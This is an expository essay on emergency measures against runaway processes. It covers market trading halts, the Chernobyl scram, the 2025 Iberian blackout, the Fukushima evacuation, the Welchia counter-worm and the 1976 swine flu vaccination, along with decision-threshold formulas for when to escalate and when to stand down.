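The rule sets when the halt ends, so nobody has to decide when the danger has passed. Each stock then reopens with an auction, in which the exchange collects orders and looks for a price that matches buyers with sellers. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, which prevents the repeated switching on and off that can occur when a response has a single threshold.

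The 7% halt came into use for the first time in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a group of exchanges and trading firms, gives the times:

| Date | Trading stopped at | Index at the close, compared with the previous close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | −9.5% |
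| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | −5.2% |

The halt of 16 March came one second after the market opened, before most of the stocks in the index had held their opening auction. Selling pressure had built up overnight, when contracts on the future value of the index had fallen by their 5% limit. Those contracts now resume trading five minutes before the stocks do, so traders have a recent price to go by.

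The mechanism itself worked well. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022), which made the rules permanent, reports that all of the more than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped trading promptly. About 5,000 trades in options (rights to buy or sell at a fixed price) still went through, and the exchanges cancelled them. Everything reopened within 30 minutes of the end of each halt.

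Whether the halts calmed the market is much less clear. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they apparently did so without causing harm. The SEC agreed that they caused no harm but found the evidence that they calmed the market inconclusive. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade group, studied the same four days and found that selling pressure eased after trading resumed. According to Investment Executive, it also found that the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which makes trading more expensive. The SEC's caution seems right, because prices might have steadied anyway after such an unusually steep fall, and four days with no comparison group cannot show whether the halts helped. China's experience with halts in 2016 was much worse.

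Other markets use halts more often. On 7 July 2026, the Korea Exchange suspended automated sell orders for five minutes, then stopped all trading for 20 minutes when its main index had fallen more than 8%. India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker as South Korean Markets Reel* (2026) counts this as the sixth full halt that year and the twelfth in the exchange's history.

Market-wide trading halts are rare in the US, so they need to be rehearsed. According to NYSE Regulation's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026), certain members of the New York Stock Exchange must take part in at least one industry-wide test a year.

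### Pausing, isolating and destroying

A trading halt pauses selling but doesn't remove the sellers or their reasons to sell, so it helps only if something changes before trading resumes, such as buyers arriving or lenders agreeing to wait. A reactor scram is also a pause, because operators can withdraw the control rods again, though they can leave them in for as long as they like. If a pause turns out to be unnecessary, people can usually undo it with little harm.

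Isolation cuts the process off from anything new it could consume, but the process may continue inside the boundary. When a company disconnects an infected network, the worm keeps running on the machines it has already infected. As with the worm filters, isolation has to be nearly complete to work. The boundary also blocks useful traffic, so it does more harm the longer it stays in place.

Destruction removes the process or its fuel for good, as when administrators erase infected computers or farmers cull a flock with bird flu. T2's rupture disk would have done this to one batch of chemicals. Completed destruction needs no upkeep, but nobody can reverse it after a false alarm, and whatever survives can grow back. If administrators reconnect erased machines without patching them, erasing 999 of every 1,000 infected machines sets a worm back by about ten doublings. That is about six hours for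 Code Red and 85 seconds for Slammer at the worms' early growth rates.

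## When the emergency measure does more harm than the process

An unnecessary scram reduces a power station's output, and an unnecessary trading halt delays investors, but emergency measures can do much more harm. A measure can feed the process it is meant to stop, or speed it up because people who expect the measure rush to act first. Devices that each protect one machine can together bring down the whole system. Some measures work as planned but do more harm than they prevent. A countermeasure that spreads by itself can also become a runaway process.

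### The Chernobyl scram

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, a Soviet type that used graphite to slow its neutrons and water to carry away the heat. The water's main effect on the chain reaction was to absorb neutrons. Steam absorbs far fewer, so boiling sped up the reaction, which made more steam. Other effects kept this feedback in check at normal power, but not at the low power of that night.

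IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, explains how a flaw in the control rods sped up the reaction in the lower core when fully withdrawn rods started to move down. Each rod had 4.5 m of graphite below its absorbing section, to keep water out of the channel while the absorber was above the core. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the 7 m core, with 1.25 m of water above and below it. As the rod moved down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up. The rods moved at about 0.4 m per second, so the graphite took about three seconds to reach the bottom of the core.

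Usually the absorbers entering at the top more than made up for it. Whether they did depended on how much absorbing material was already in the core, which engineers expressed as an equivalent number of rods. A Soviet commission, whose report INSAG-7 reprints, gave these results from research after the accident:

| Rods' worth of absorption in the core | Effect of a scram |
|---|---|
| About 30 | Strong slowing of the reaction |
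| About 15, the permitted minimum | Only weak slowing in the first six seconds |
| 7 | Faster reaction for the first eight seconds |

Later calculations put the figure that night at 8. The operators had withdrawn most of the rods to compensate for xenon, a neutron-absorbing gas that had built up in the fuel. They probably did not know the figure, because the computer that worked it out was about 50 m from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes for each calculation. They also believed that the minimum existed to help them distribute power evenly through the core, and nobody had told them that it affected the scram.

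At 01:23:04 operators began a turbine test, and four of the eight cooling pumps started to slow down. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency button. Three seconds later, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, alarms showed that power was rising too fast and had passed 530 MW, up from 200 MW before the test. The control rods jammed about halfway down.

Experts disagree about whether the scram started the power surge or worsened one that had already begun. In 1986, Soviet officials said that the slowing pumps had let more water boil, and that the resulting rise in power might have prompted the operators to press the scram button. The later commission found no recorded rise in power before the button was pressed and concluded that pressing it started the accident, though it could not establish why anyone had done so. INSAG thought that extra steam had probably added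 to the surge, and called the falling rods "probably a decisive contributory factor".

Computer models show that the rods could have started the surge but could hardly have destroyed the reactor alone. In *A simplified analysis of the Chernobyl accident*, Mercier, Yang and colleagues (2021) simulated a small block of fuel and control channels. Inserting the rods raised k, the ratio of neutrons in one generation to those in the last, by about 0.4% when xenon was present in the upper half of the core, and lowered it by about 0.3% when there was no xenon. The 0.4% rise would not have made the reactor prompt critical, given their assumed delayed-neutron share of about 0.6%. In their account, the first surge burst about half the tubes that held the cooling water. The water in those tubes turned to steam within about a second, which pushed k far past the prompt-critical threshold.

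*Time-independent neutronic analysis of the Chernobyl accident* also attributes most of the effect to vaporised water and "only a minor role" to the rods. This is compatible with INSAG's view, because a small increase in reactivity can set off a much larger feedback. In *The Sensitivity of Positive Scram Reactivity to Neutronic Decoupling in the RBMK-1000*, Chan and Dastur (1989) found that a scram would speed up the reaction across a wide range of patterns in which power was lower in the middle of the core than at the top and bottom. Reconstructions of the core before the accident show this pattern, so the rods probably added to the surge, whatever began it.

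The commission also judged that for most of an hour, from about 00:30, any scram, automatic or manual, would have damaged the core, though it wanted further studies to confirm this. In 1986 INSAG wrote that an automatic trip that the operators had blocked would have saved the reactor. INSAG-7 withdrew that statement because the trip might only have destroyed the reactor earlier.

### China's trading halts

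After large swings in Chinese share prices in 2015, the country's securities regulator introduced market-wide halts similar to the American ones but with much tighter limits. If the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, fell 5% below the previous day's close, trading would stop for 15 minutes. If it fell 7%, the market would close for the day.

The index reached both limits on 4 January 2016, the first trading day under the rule. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in an early version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, report that it took only seven minutes after the halt to fall from the first limit to the second. On 7 January the market closed for the day half an hour after opening, with half of that time spent in the halt. The regulator suspended the rule the same day.

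Traders had reason to hurry because anyone who wanted to sell that day had to do so before the market closed, and the closer the index came to the 7% threshold, the less time remained. Economists call this the magnet effect because the threshold seems to attract the price. The final version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows that the effect can arise without panic, and even when everyone has the same information.

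Their model has two groups of investors who disagree about how fast a company's profits will grow. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy extra shares. In a market that never closes, the share price is a weighted average of what the two groups think the share is worth, and each group's weight is its part of the total wealth. A halt changes this in three steps:

1. While the market is closed, the optimists cannot sell. If they still owe money, bad news during the closure could ruin them, so they will not carry any debt into it.
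2. They must therefore sell their extra shares before the halt, and only the pessimists can buy them. At the threshold, the price has to match the pessimists' estimate, however little of the wealth they own.
3. Everyone can foresee this, so the optimists start selling earlier. The price falls faster as it approaches the threshold, and its swings get larger.

Suppose optimists value a share at 100 and own 80% of the wealth, while pessimists value it at 90. Without halts, the price is about 98. At the threshold that triggers a halt, the price has to be 90, although nobody has changed their mind about the company. The gap between the two prices is widest when the pessimists own little, so the harm can be greatest in a market where almost everyone is optimistic.

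Halts also help in the model by making the very largest daily price swings rarer, though medium-sized swings become more common. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), investors may end up better or worse off overall, depending on whether they trade mainly to share risk or out of irrational speculation.

The evidence from China fits the theory but cannot prove it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* examined both days and found that the halts delayed the market's adjustment to a new price and contributed to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) measured a related pull towards the upper price limits of individual stocks. By one measure, that pull was six times as strong when the index came within 3% of the market-wide threshold, but the study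 covered only a small group of stocks.

Investors also had other reasons to sell that week. The currency was weakening, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The CSI 300 lost about a fifth of its value in January, mostly on the two days with halts, but it kept falling after the regulator suspended the rule. On 11 January it fell by about 5% without reaching 7%, as the magnet theory would predict once the halts were gone, but one day is weak evidence.

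Evidence from the United States is mixed. Chen and colleagues report that on 27 October 1997, trading stopped for 30 minutes after the Dow Jones index fell 350 points. When trading resumed, the index took only 24 minutes to reach the next limit, a 550-point fall, and the market closed early. The exchanges then widened the limits considerably. In March 2020, none of the four halts triggered by a 7% fall led to a second halt at 13%, although one nearly did on 16 March.

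The magnet effect is therefore probably real, but nobody has measured its size well. China's rule was unusually prone to it, because only two percentage points separated a short pause from the loss of a whole day's trading, compared with 13 in the US. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes triggering halts by volatility instead of price. In its model this reduces the effect, because traders no longer have a fixed price that they rush to trade before reaching.

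### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity within about 90 seconds. Power stations had disconnected to protect themselves from high voltage, and each disconnection raised the voltage for the rest. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

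Voltage depends largely on reactive power, energy that swings back and forth between the grid and the equipment on it without doing useful work. Voltage rises when some equipment supplies more reactive power than other equipment absorbs. Long lines supply it when they carry little current. Power stations can absorb it, and large coils called shunt reactors are built to do so.

Earlier that day, voltage and power flows had begun to swing. The operators calmed the swings by cutting exports and connecting more lines, but this also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. During the swings, they had disconnected shunt reactors, coils that lower the voltage, because it was temporarily too low. Reconnecting them required manual switching, and at 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was in use. The operators had also asked for another gas-fired plant to help control the voltage.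 The plant needed an hour and a half to start, according to *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), a report by Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica.

The collapse then went as follows, according to ENTSO-E and Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Small wind and solar plants stop supplying 208 MW, and net demand rises by about 317 MW, perhaps because rooftop solar panels disconnect |
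| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects plants supplying 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, 928 MW |
| 12:33:19–12:33:22 | Automatic load shedding disconnects customers; the alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:24 | The Spanish and Portuguese grids collapse |

Many of the wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When one disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, and the voltage rose further. As in an epidemic, the process runs away if each megawatt that disconnects raises the voltage enough to disconnect more than one other.

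Each plant had protection that disconnected it when the voltage rose too high, because overvoltage can destroy expensive equipment. But Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts (kV) on its 400 kV lines, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, and ENTSO-E found only a small margin between the Spanish limit and the voltage at which plants disconnect. Some disconnected while the grid was still below that limit. When the Granada transformer tripped, the 400 kV grid was at only 417.9 kV, although the transformer's lower-voltage side was above its own limit. ENTSO-E found that many protection settings either broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs.

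Load shedding failed to stop the collapse and may have made it worse. Disconnecting customers helps when the frequency is falling, but it also removes equipment that absorbs reactive power and leaves the lines lightly loaded, both of which raise the voltage. Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain* reports that the Spanish government thought load shedding might have contributed to the surge in this way. Red Eléctrica (2025) said that the shedding on the transmission grid had worked correctly. Both statements can be true, because the relays worked as designed but were designed for a different kind of emergency. Load shedding cannot have started the collapse, though, since more than 2.5 gigawatts had already been lost when the shedding began.

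The dispute about responsibility concerns the minutes before the blackout in Spain and Portugal. Red Eléctrica stressed that conventional power stations had not responded adequately to the changing voltage, which the rules required them to control. ENTSO-E confirmed that some had missed their targets, but noted that the rules did not specify how quickly they had to respond and set no financial penalty for missing the target. It named no single cause, and its mandate was technical, so it expressly left liability to national authorities. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation.

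### The Fukushima evacuation

An evacuation can kill more people than it saves, even though it reliably reduces exposure to radiation and does not make the reactor accident itself worse. On the evening of 11 March 2011, the Japanese government ordered people within 3 km of Fukushima Daiichi to leave. It extended the zone to 10 km the next morning and to 20 km that evening. More than 150,000 people eventually left their homes, some on their own initiative.

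Hospital patients suffered most. *Loss of life after evacuation* (Tanigawa et al., 2012) reports that more than 50 patients died during or soon after the evacuation, probably from cold, dehydration and the worsening of existing illnesses. Buses carried bedridden patients for many hours without medical staff, because nobody had arranged for hospitals to receive them.

*Mortality risk amongst nursing home residents evacuated after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Nomura et al., 2013) followed 328 residents of five nursing homes in the city of Minamisoma. Within about a year, 75 of them had died, and the death rate was 2.7 times as high as before the disaster. The distance they travelled made no clear difference, but the change in death rate varied between homes, and at one the rate did not rise. Much of the danger therefore seems to have come from how staff carried out the move and cared for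 residents afterwards.

Fukushima Prefecture has recognised more than 2,300 "disaster-related deaths", a category for people who died from the strain of the disaster and its aftermath rather than directly from the earthquake or tsunami. This figure is too high as an estimate of deaths from the evacuation, because it includes people who had lost their homes to the tsunami and would have had to leave anyway. It is also not a medical estimate, because local committees decide each case, partly to determine compensation.

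By 2012, officials had attributed about 600 deaths to the Fukushima evacuation and other non-radiation causes. Estimates of the radiation deaths avoided are much lower. In *Worldwide health effects of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident* (2012), Ten Hoeve and Jacobson calculated that the evacuation had prevented at most 245, and more probably a few dozen. They assumed that even the smallest dose carries a proportionate risk of cancer, which many scientists consider cautious.

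A comparison for a single group avoids most of the problems with the prefecture's count. Murakami and colleagues (2015), in *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than the Radiation Risk?*, compared days of life lost among residents and staff of nursing homes under different scenarios:

| Scenario | Days of life lost, all people together |
|---|---|
| The rapid evacuation that took place | 11,000, from the evacuation |
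| A carefully planned evacuation three months later | 27, from radiation |
| Staying, with a dose of 20 millisieverts (mSv) each | 1,100, from radiation |
| Staying, with a dose of 100 mSv each | 5,800, from radiation |

Even at 100 mSv, well above what most people in the region would have received, radiation would have shortened lives about half as much as the hurried move did. This result applies to frail old people, who face a high risk from moving and have little time left to develop cancer. Both risks are different for a family with small children.

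The J-value is a way to judge the permanent or long-term relocation that followed. It compares the cost of a safety measure with the most that people could reasonably spend on the extra life it gives them. The method assumes that quality of life depends on income, G, and remaining life expectancy, X, in the form

Q = G^(1−ε) × X

where ε measures how quickly extra income loses its value to people. A measure that lengthens life by a small amount δX while costing δG a year leaves Q unchanged when

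δG / G = δX / ((1 − ε) X)

Paying this amount every year for the remaining X years comes to G × δX / (1 − ε) in total. J is the actual cost divided by that total, so a measure with a J above 1 costs more than the added life is worth. For example, with an income of $40,000, an ε of 0.9 and a gain of three months (0.25 years), the limit is 40,000 × 0.25 / 0.1 = $100,000 per person.

Waddington, Thomas and colleagues applied the method in *J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi* (2017). They estimated that people from the worst-affected towns near Fukushima would have lost up to about three months of life expectancy if they had stayed. They concluded that the J-value did not support relocating any of the 160,000 people who stayed away long term. At Chernobyl, it supported relocating only 9–22% of the 335,000 people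 whom the authorities eventually moved.

The main objection is that these calculations use doses that nobody knew in March 2011. Reactors were still exploding, and officials feared for the spent fuel stored at Unit 4. Later that month the chairman of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, Shunsuke Kondo, gave the government a worst-case scenario in which people might have to leave areas up to 250 km away, including Tokyo. Officials also could not have known that the wind would carry most of the radioactive material out to sea. The decision to evacuate could have been right at the time even though it turned out badly.

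This objection is strong for the first days but much weaker for the following years, because within months the authorities had measured the radiation across the region and could compare the risk of returning with the harm of staying away. The objection is also no excuse for the deaths among patients. Anyone could have known in advance that a long bus journey without care endangers bedridden people, however much radiation escapes. Those patients could have stayed indoors with their staff until ambulances and hospital beds were ready.

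The J-value counts only length of life, so it leaves out the fear of radiation and the loss of a home and community. It also uses averages, though children are more sensitive to radiation than adults. Including the loss of homes would strengthen the case against relocation, while giving more weight to children and to fear would weaken it. The J-value therefore gives good reason not to move everyone for years, but it is not enough to determine what each family should have done.

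### The Welchia worm

On 11 August 2003 a worm called Blaster began to spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a patch in July, but many people had not installed it. A week later a second worm, Welchia (also known as Nachi), entered computers through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, downloaded the patch from Microsoft, installed it and restarted the machine. Its unknown author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

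Welchia did more damage to many networks than Blaster had. Before attacking an address, it sent a short test message, called a ping, to check whether a computer was there. Every infected machine pinged long runs of addresses as fast as it could. Five hundred infected machines in a company, each sending 200 pings of 92 bytes every second, would produce about 74 megabits per second, most of a typical office network's capacity at the time. Some routers also failed because they stored an entry for every new address.

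The day after Welchia appeared, it disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks and call centres. It also slowed much of the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network. In September, it forced the US State Department to shut down its visa-applicant checking system for several hours.

A countermeasure that copies itself has to spread fast, because it starts late. Suppose the original worm grows at the rate r₁ and the counter-worm starts a time d later and grows at the rate r₂. If both start from one machine, they reach the same size when r₂(t − d) = r₁t, which gives

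t = r₂d / (r₂ − r₁)

If the original worm has a head start of d, a counter-worm that grows twice as fast catches up 2d after the original's release. One that grows only 10% faster needs 11d, by which time either worm may have run out of machines, and one that grows at the same speed never catches up. Whoever writes the counter-worm is therefore under pressure to make it more aggressive than the original, which increases its traffic. Welchia did not need this speed, because Blaster had stopped growing exponentially by the time Welchia appeared. A slow search would have patched the same machines with less disruption.

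Welchia removed some copies of Blaster and closed the flaw on some computers, but it could patch only the English, Chinese and Korean versions of Windows. In *The Blaster Worm: Then and Now* (2005), Bailey, Cooke and colleagues found Blaster still spreading a year after the outbreak. The computers' owners had also not agreed to Welchia's changes. A company that had postponed the patch to check whether it would break important software lost that choice, and its staff had no way to slow or stop Welchia.

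### What designers could have tested

Welchia's author could easily have estimated its traffic by running the worm on a few dozen computers on an isolated network, counting the pings each one sent, and multiplying by the number of machines in a large company. The test would also have given the author a reason to limit the worm's speed and to add a way to stop it before 2004.

Engineers could have simulated a rapid voltage rise on the Iberian grid with every automatic protection active, including load shedding. Tests based only on a shortage of generation would have shown the relays working well. ENTSO-E now recommends updating the defence plans to deal with fast voltage changes. Engineers could also have audited plants' protection settings without any simulation. A small warning came about an hour and a half before the blackout when, according to Red Eléctrica, the voltage rose by about 30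 kV at some substations in five minutes and two railway transformers disconnected, although the transmission grid was within its limits.

Trading halts are harder to test because traders change their behaviour once they know the rule. Chen and colleagues warn that using price records from before a rule took effect can lead to severe underestimates of how often the market will reach the limit. Chinese officials could still have used those records to estimate a minimum frequency, and they had the American closure of 1997 as an example of limits set too close together. Laboratory markets, in which volunteers trade for real money with and without a halt, could have shown whether people rush to sell near the limit, but not how strong that rush would be among millions of investors.

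Even without knowing how large a release would be, planners at Fukushima could have tested the evacuation with a drill that included the hospitals. They would have had to count the bedridden patients, find ambulances and staff for them, and ask other hospitals for beds. Japan's emergency plans at the time covered only 8 to 10 km around a plant, so hospitals farther out had little reason to prepare. The planners could also have compared the expected deaths from moving frail patients with the radiation risk at several doses, as Murakami and colleagues did afterwards.

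In November and December 1983, before the Chernobyl accident, engineers measured how rods entering from the top raised power during the first start-ups of Chernobyl Unit 4 and a similar reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. The designers knew the result and proposed changing the rods and limiting how many could be fully withdrawn. According to INSAG-7, nobody carried out these proposals, apparently because many people believed the dangerous conditions would never occur. After the accident, engineers installed a faster shutdown system that inserts its rods in 2.5 seconds.

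## Deciding when to escalate and when to stand down

An emergency measure can do more harm than the process it stops, so whoever can order one needs to know roughly how likely a real runaway must be to justify the order. They also need to know when they can safely end the measure.

### The escalation threshold

Suppose officials see signs of a runaway process, but the alarm may be false. Let p be the probability that the runaway is real, and L the loss if it is real and nothing stops it. An emergency measure costs C and stops a real runaway with probability e. A milder measure costs c and succeeds with probability g. Officials pay for whichever measure they choose even if the alarm was false, so the expected losses are

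emergency measure: C + p(1 − e)L

milder measure: c + p(1 − g)L

The emergency measure has the lower expected loss when

p > (C − c) / ((e − g) × L)

The top of the fraction is the extra loss the emergency measure causes, and the bottom is the extra loss it prevents if the runaway is real.

Take L = 1,000, C = 100, c = 5 and g = 0.5, in any unit of cost. If the emergency measure works 90% of the time, the threshold is 95 / (0.4 × 1,000), or about 24%. If it works only 55% of the time, the threshold is 95 / (0.05 × 1,000), or 190%. No probability can be that high, so the measure is never worth using, even against a runaway that is certainly real:

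| Probability that the runaway is real | Expected loss, milder measure | Expected loss, emergency measure with e = 0.9 | Expected loss, emergency measure with e = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55 | 110 | 145 |
| 50% | 255 | 150 | 325 |
| 100% | 505 | 200 | 550 |

The same method shows that doing nothing is best if p is below c / (gL), which is 1% here. The milder measure is best if p is between 1% and 24%.

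A drastic measure therefore needs to be clearly more effective than the milder one, not just stronger. If it can make the process worse, as the Chernobyl scram could, e may be lower than g, and then no loss is large enough to justify it. But if e is even slightly higher than g, a large enough L will justify almost any measure. With L = 10,000, the measure that works 55% of the time has a threshold of only 19%. Officials should therefore question an estimate of L as closely as an estimate of p.

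### Later emergencies and the value of waiting

The formula leaves out any damage to people's ability to respond next time. After a false alarm, for example, the public may be less willing to cooperate. Suppose there is a 50% chance of another runaway of the same size, and a false alarm now would lower the chance of stopping that one from 90% to 70%. The expected damage, D, is 0.5 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 100, as much as the measure itself costs. Since only a false alarm does this damage, the threshold becomes

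p > (C − c + D) / ((e − g)L + D)

which raises it from 24% to 39%.

The formula also assumes that officials have to choose immediately. Suppose they could wait until they know whether the runaway is real, but the process would grow in the meantime and lower the emergency measure's chance of success from e to e′. If they wait, they pay C only when the runaway is real. Waiting is better than acting now if

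(1 − p)C > p(e − e′)L

The left side is what officials gain by avoiding a false alarm, and the right side is what they lose as the process grows. With p at 30% and the earlier numbers, waiting is better as long as the chance of success stays above two thirds. If that chance falls by ten percentage points with each doubling, officials can wait for two doublings. That is two weeks for a process that doubles weekly and 17 seconds for the Slammer worm.

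Evidence is rarely conclusive, but it can still be worth waiting for. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without further tests above the higher one, and test only in between, where the result could change the decision. Officials who want more data before acting should likewise be able to say which data would change their minds.

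### Cheap alarms and ruinous responses

When a response works well and has little downside, the threshold for using it is so low that most alarms at that level will be false. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse uses this to explain why the body's defences, such as panic, pain and vomiting, so often start without good reason. In Nesse (2018), *The smoke detector principle*, an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories, and an attack would do as much harm as losing 10,000. If fleeing gives complete protection, the animal should flee whenever the probability of a lion is above 1%.

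At exactly that threshold, 99 of every 100 flights are false alarms, and the animal is still right to flee. In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, Nesse assumes that fleeing uses 300 calories and that staying when a lion is there does harm equivalent to losing 300,000, which makes 999 of every 1,000 flights at the threshold unnecessary. The overall share of false alarms is lower, because many noises more clearly come from a lion. People accept a smoke detector that sometimes goes off when they burn toast for the same reason.

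Nesse describes the principle as a special case that applies when the response does much less harm than it prevents. If fleeing used 9,000 calories, the animal should wait until it was 90% sure of the danger. The principle therefore doesn't support connecting a sensitive alarm directly to a ruinous response, such as shutting down a country's electricity. An animal also flees many times in its life, so the benefits of caution can make up for its false alarms, but a country that ruins itself over one false alarm may never benefit from its caution.

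Honeybees have to decide when to escalate because stinging can kill the bee. *Honeybee communication during collective defence is shaped by predation* models a colony that learns when to sting. More false alarms make the modelled bees less likely to sting at first, but as alarm pheromone from other bees builds up, the probability of stinging rises to about the same maximum however common false alarms are. Bees can thus raise the alarm at little risk to themselves and save stinging for when more of them have detected a threat.

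An alarm from even a very good detector may not justify an emergency measure on its own. Suppose one disturbance in 1,000 is a real runaway, and a detector gives an alarm for 99% of real ones and 1% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 disturbances, it gives 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so an alarm means only a 9% chance of a real runaway. That is enough for the milder measure in the earlier example but well below the 24% needed for the emergency measure. If a second detector with independent errors also gives an alarm, the probability rises to 91%. Requiring alarms from two of a reactor's sensors before a scram has the same effect.

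### The 1976 swine flu vaccination

In February 1976, influenza broke out among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. Most virus samples were that winter's usual strain, but some resembled the virus of the 1918 pandemic, the deadliest on record. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) reports that blood tests showed this virus had spread to more than 200 recruits. In March, David Sencer, then director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), proposed vaccinating the whole US population, and President Gerald Ford announced the programme later that month.

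The pandemic never came. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study commissioned by the next health secretary, reports that more than 40 million people received the vaccine between 1 October and 16 December, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. Only one new case of swine flu appeared in that time, in Missouri. But doctors began to report Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal form of paralysis, in recently vaccinated people, and the government suspended the programme.

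*Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979) counted 1,098 people who developed the syndrome between October and January. Of these, 532 had recently been vaccinated, though some would have fallen ill anyway. The paper estimated that the vaccine caused just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or about 400 among 40 million people. Neustadt and Fineberg cite an early estimate that put the risk of death at one in two million, or about 20 deaths.

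Vaccination was easy to justify compared with doing nothing. If it would have prevented 20,000 deaths in a pandemic, any chance of a pandemic above 0.1% would have outweighed 20 deaths from the vaccine. Sencer and Millar defended the programme by arguing that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake.

But the government could also have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus reappeared, as one member of its advisory committee suggested. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg conclude that making the vaccine and giving it should have been separate decisions. Only manufacturing had an urgent deadline, because the companies grew the virus in fertilised hens' eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters now that the year's production had ended. Sencer's proposal combined the two decisions and gave his superiors two weeks to make both.

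In the formula, a stockpile raises g, the milder option's chance of success, and so raises the threshold for vaccinating everyone immediately. Experts disagreed about how much a stockpile would have helped. Public health officials feared that once the virus had spread, it would move faster than any vaccination campaign. The programme's record partly supports this. Officials had ordered 146 million doses, and giving them all would have taken 23 weeks at the highest weekly rate that Neustadt and Fineberg report, 6.4 million. Sceptics in the states said that they could have planned and finished the vaccinations within two months if the virus had returned. Even in two months, cases would have doubled about 11 times at the pace of the 2009 pandemic, when they doubled about every five and a half days.

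The case for deciding separately whether to prepare and whether to vaccinate is strong even if a stockpile would have been much less effective. Nobody could get the vaccine before October, so the government could have prepared everything and left the decision to vaccinate until September. By early August, six months had passed without a case anywhere in the world. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have tied the start of vaccination to an automatic trigger, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. They also recommend asking, as one adviser had asked Sencer, what evidence would make the government change course, and to what.

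One member of the advisory committee told Neustadt and Fineberg that the committee had reasoned that if the government ran the programme, public health was safe with or without a pandemic, and the only bad outcome was a pandemic without a programme. This amounts to setting C at zero, which makes the threshold zero, so any possibility of a pandemic is enough to justify the programme. The officials therefore had little use for an estimate of p, and Sencer was proud of having refused to give one.

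The programme also did some damage to later responses. In January 1977 a different strain, A/Victoria, broke out in a Miami nursing home. The only vaccine stocks against it were mixed with the suspended swine flu vaccine, and ten days passed before the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, released them for people at high risk. Neustadt and Fineberg also expected people to accuse the CDC of crying wolf when it next proposed something new in preventive medicine. But they conceded that nobody had good information on the wider public's views, and that the publicity might have made flu vaccination better known.

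The syndrome would have been hard to foresee. According to NEJM, the 1976 vaccine raised the risk to between 4.0 and 7.8 times the normal level in the six weeks after vaccination. Studies of later flu vaccines found either no increase or about one extra case per million. But officials could have expected that watching 40 million people closely would turn up some rare side effect, and could have decided beforehand how to respond.

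### Automatic triggers and human authorisation

Asking a person to confirm an alarm means waiting for evidence, so the same inequality applies. After one alarm in the detector example, the probability of a real runaway is 9%, and a check that exposes every false alarm is worthwhile however long it takes. After two alarms, the probability is 91%, and the same check is worthwhile only if the delay lowers the chance of success by less than about one percentage point.

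Human judgement compares less well with an automatic trigger when people's checks are unreliable. Someone who has to shut down a business or close a city may hesitate for reasons unrelated to the evidence, such as fear of blame. An automatic trigger avoids this, provided people agree on it while calm. It can also prevent political interference. Neustadt and Fineberg thought it could have reassured Sencer if he feared that budget officials or a president running for election would later block the vaccinations.

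Rules have the opposite weakness, because they take no account of evidence that their designers did not expect. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles and that the system was new. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning. A rule requiring a nuclear response to such a warning would have been disastrous. But one good decision does not show how often people in Petrov's position would be right.

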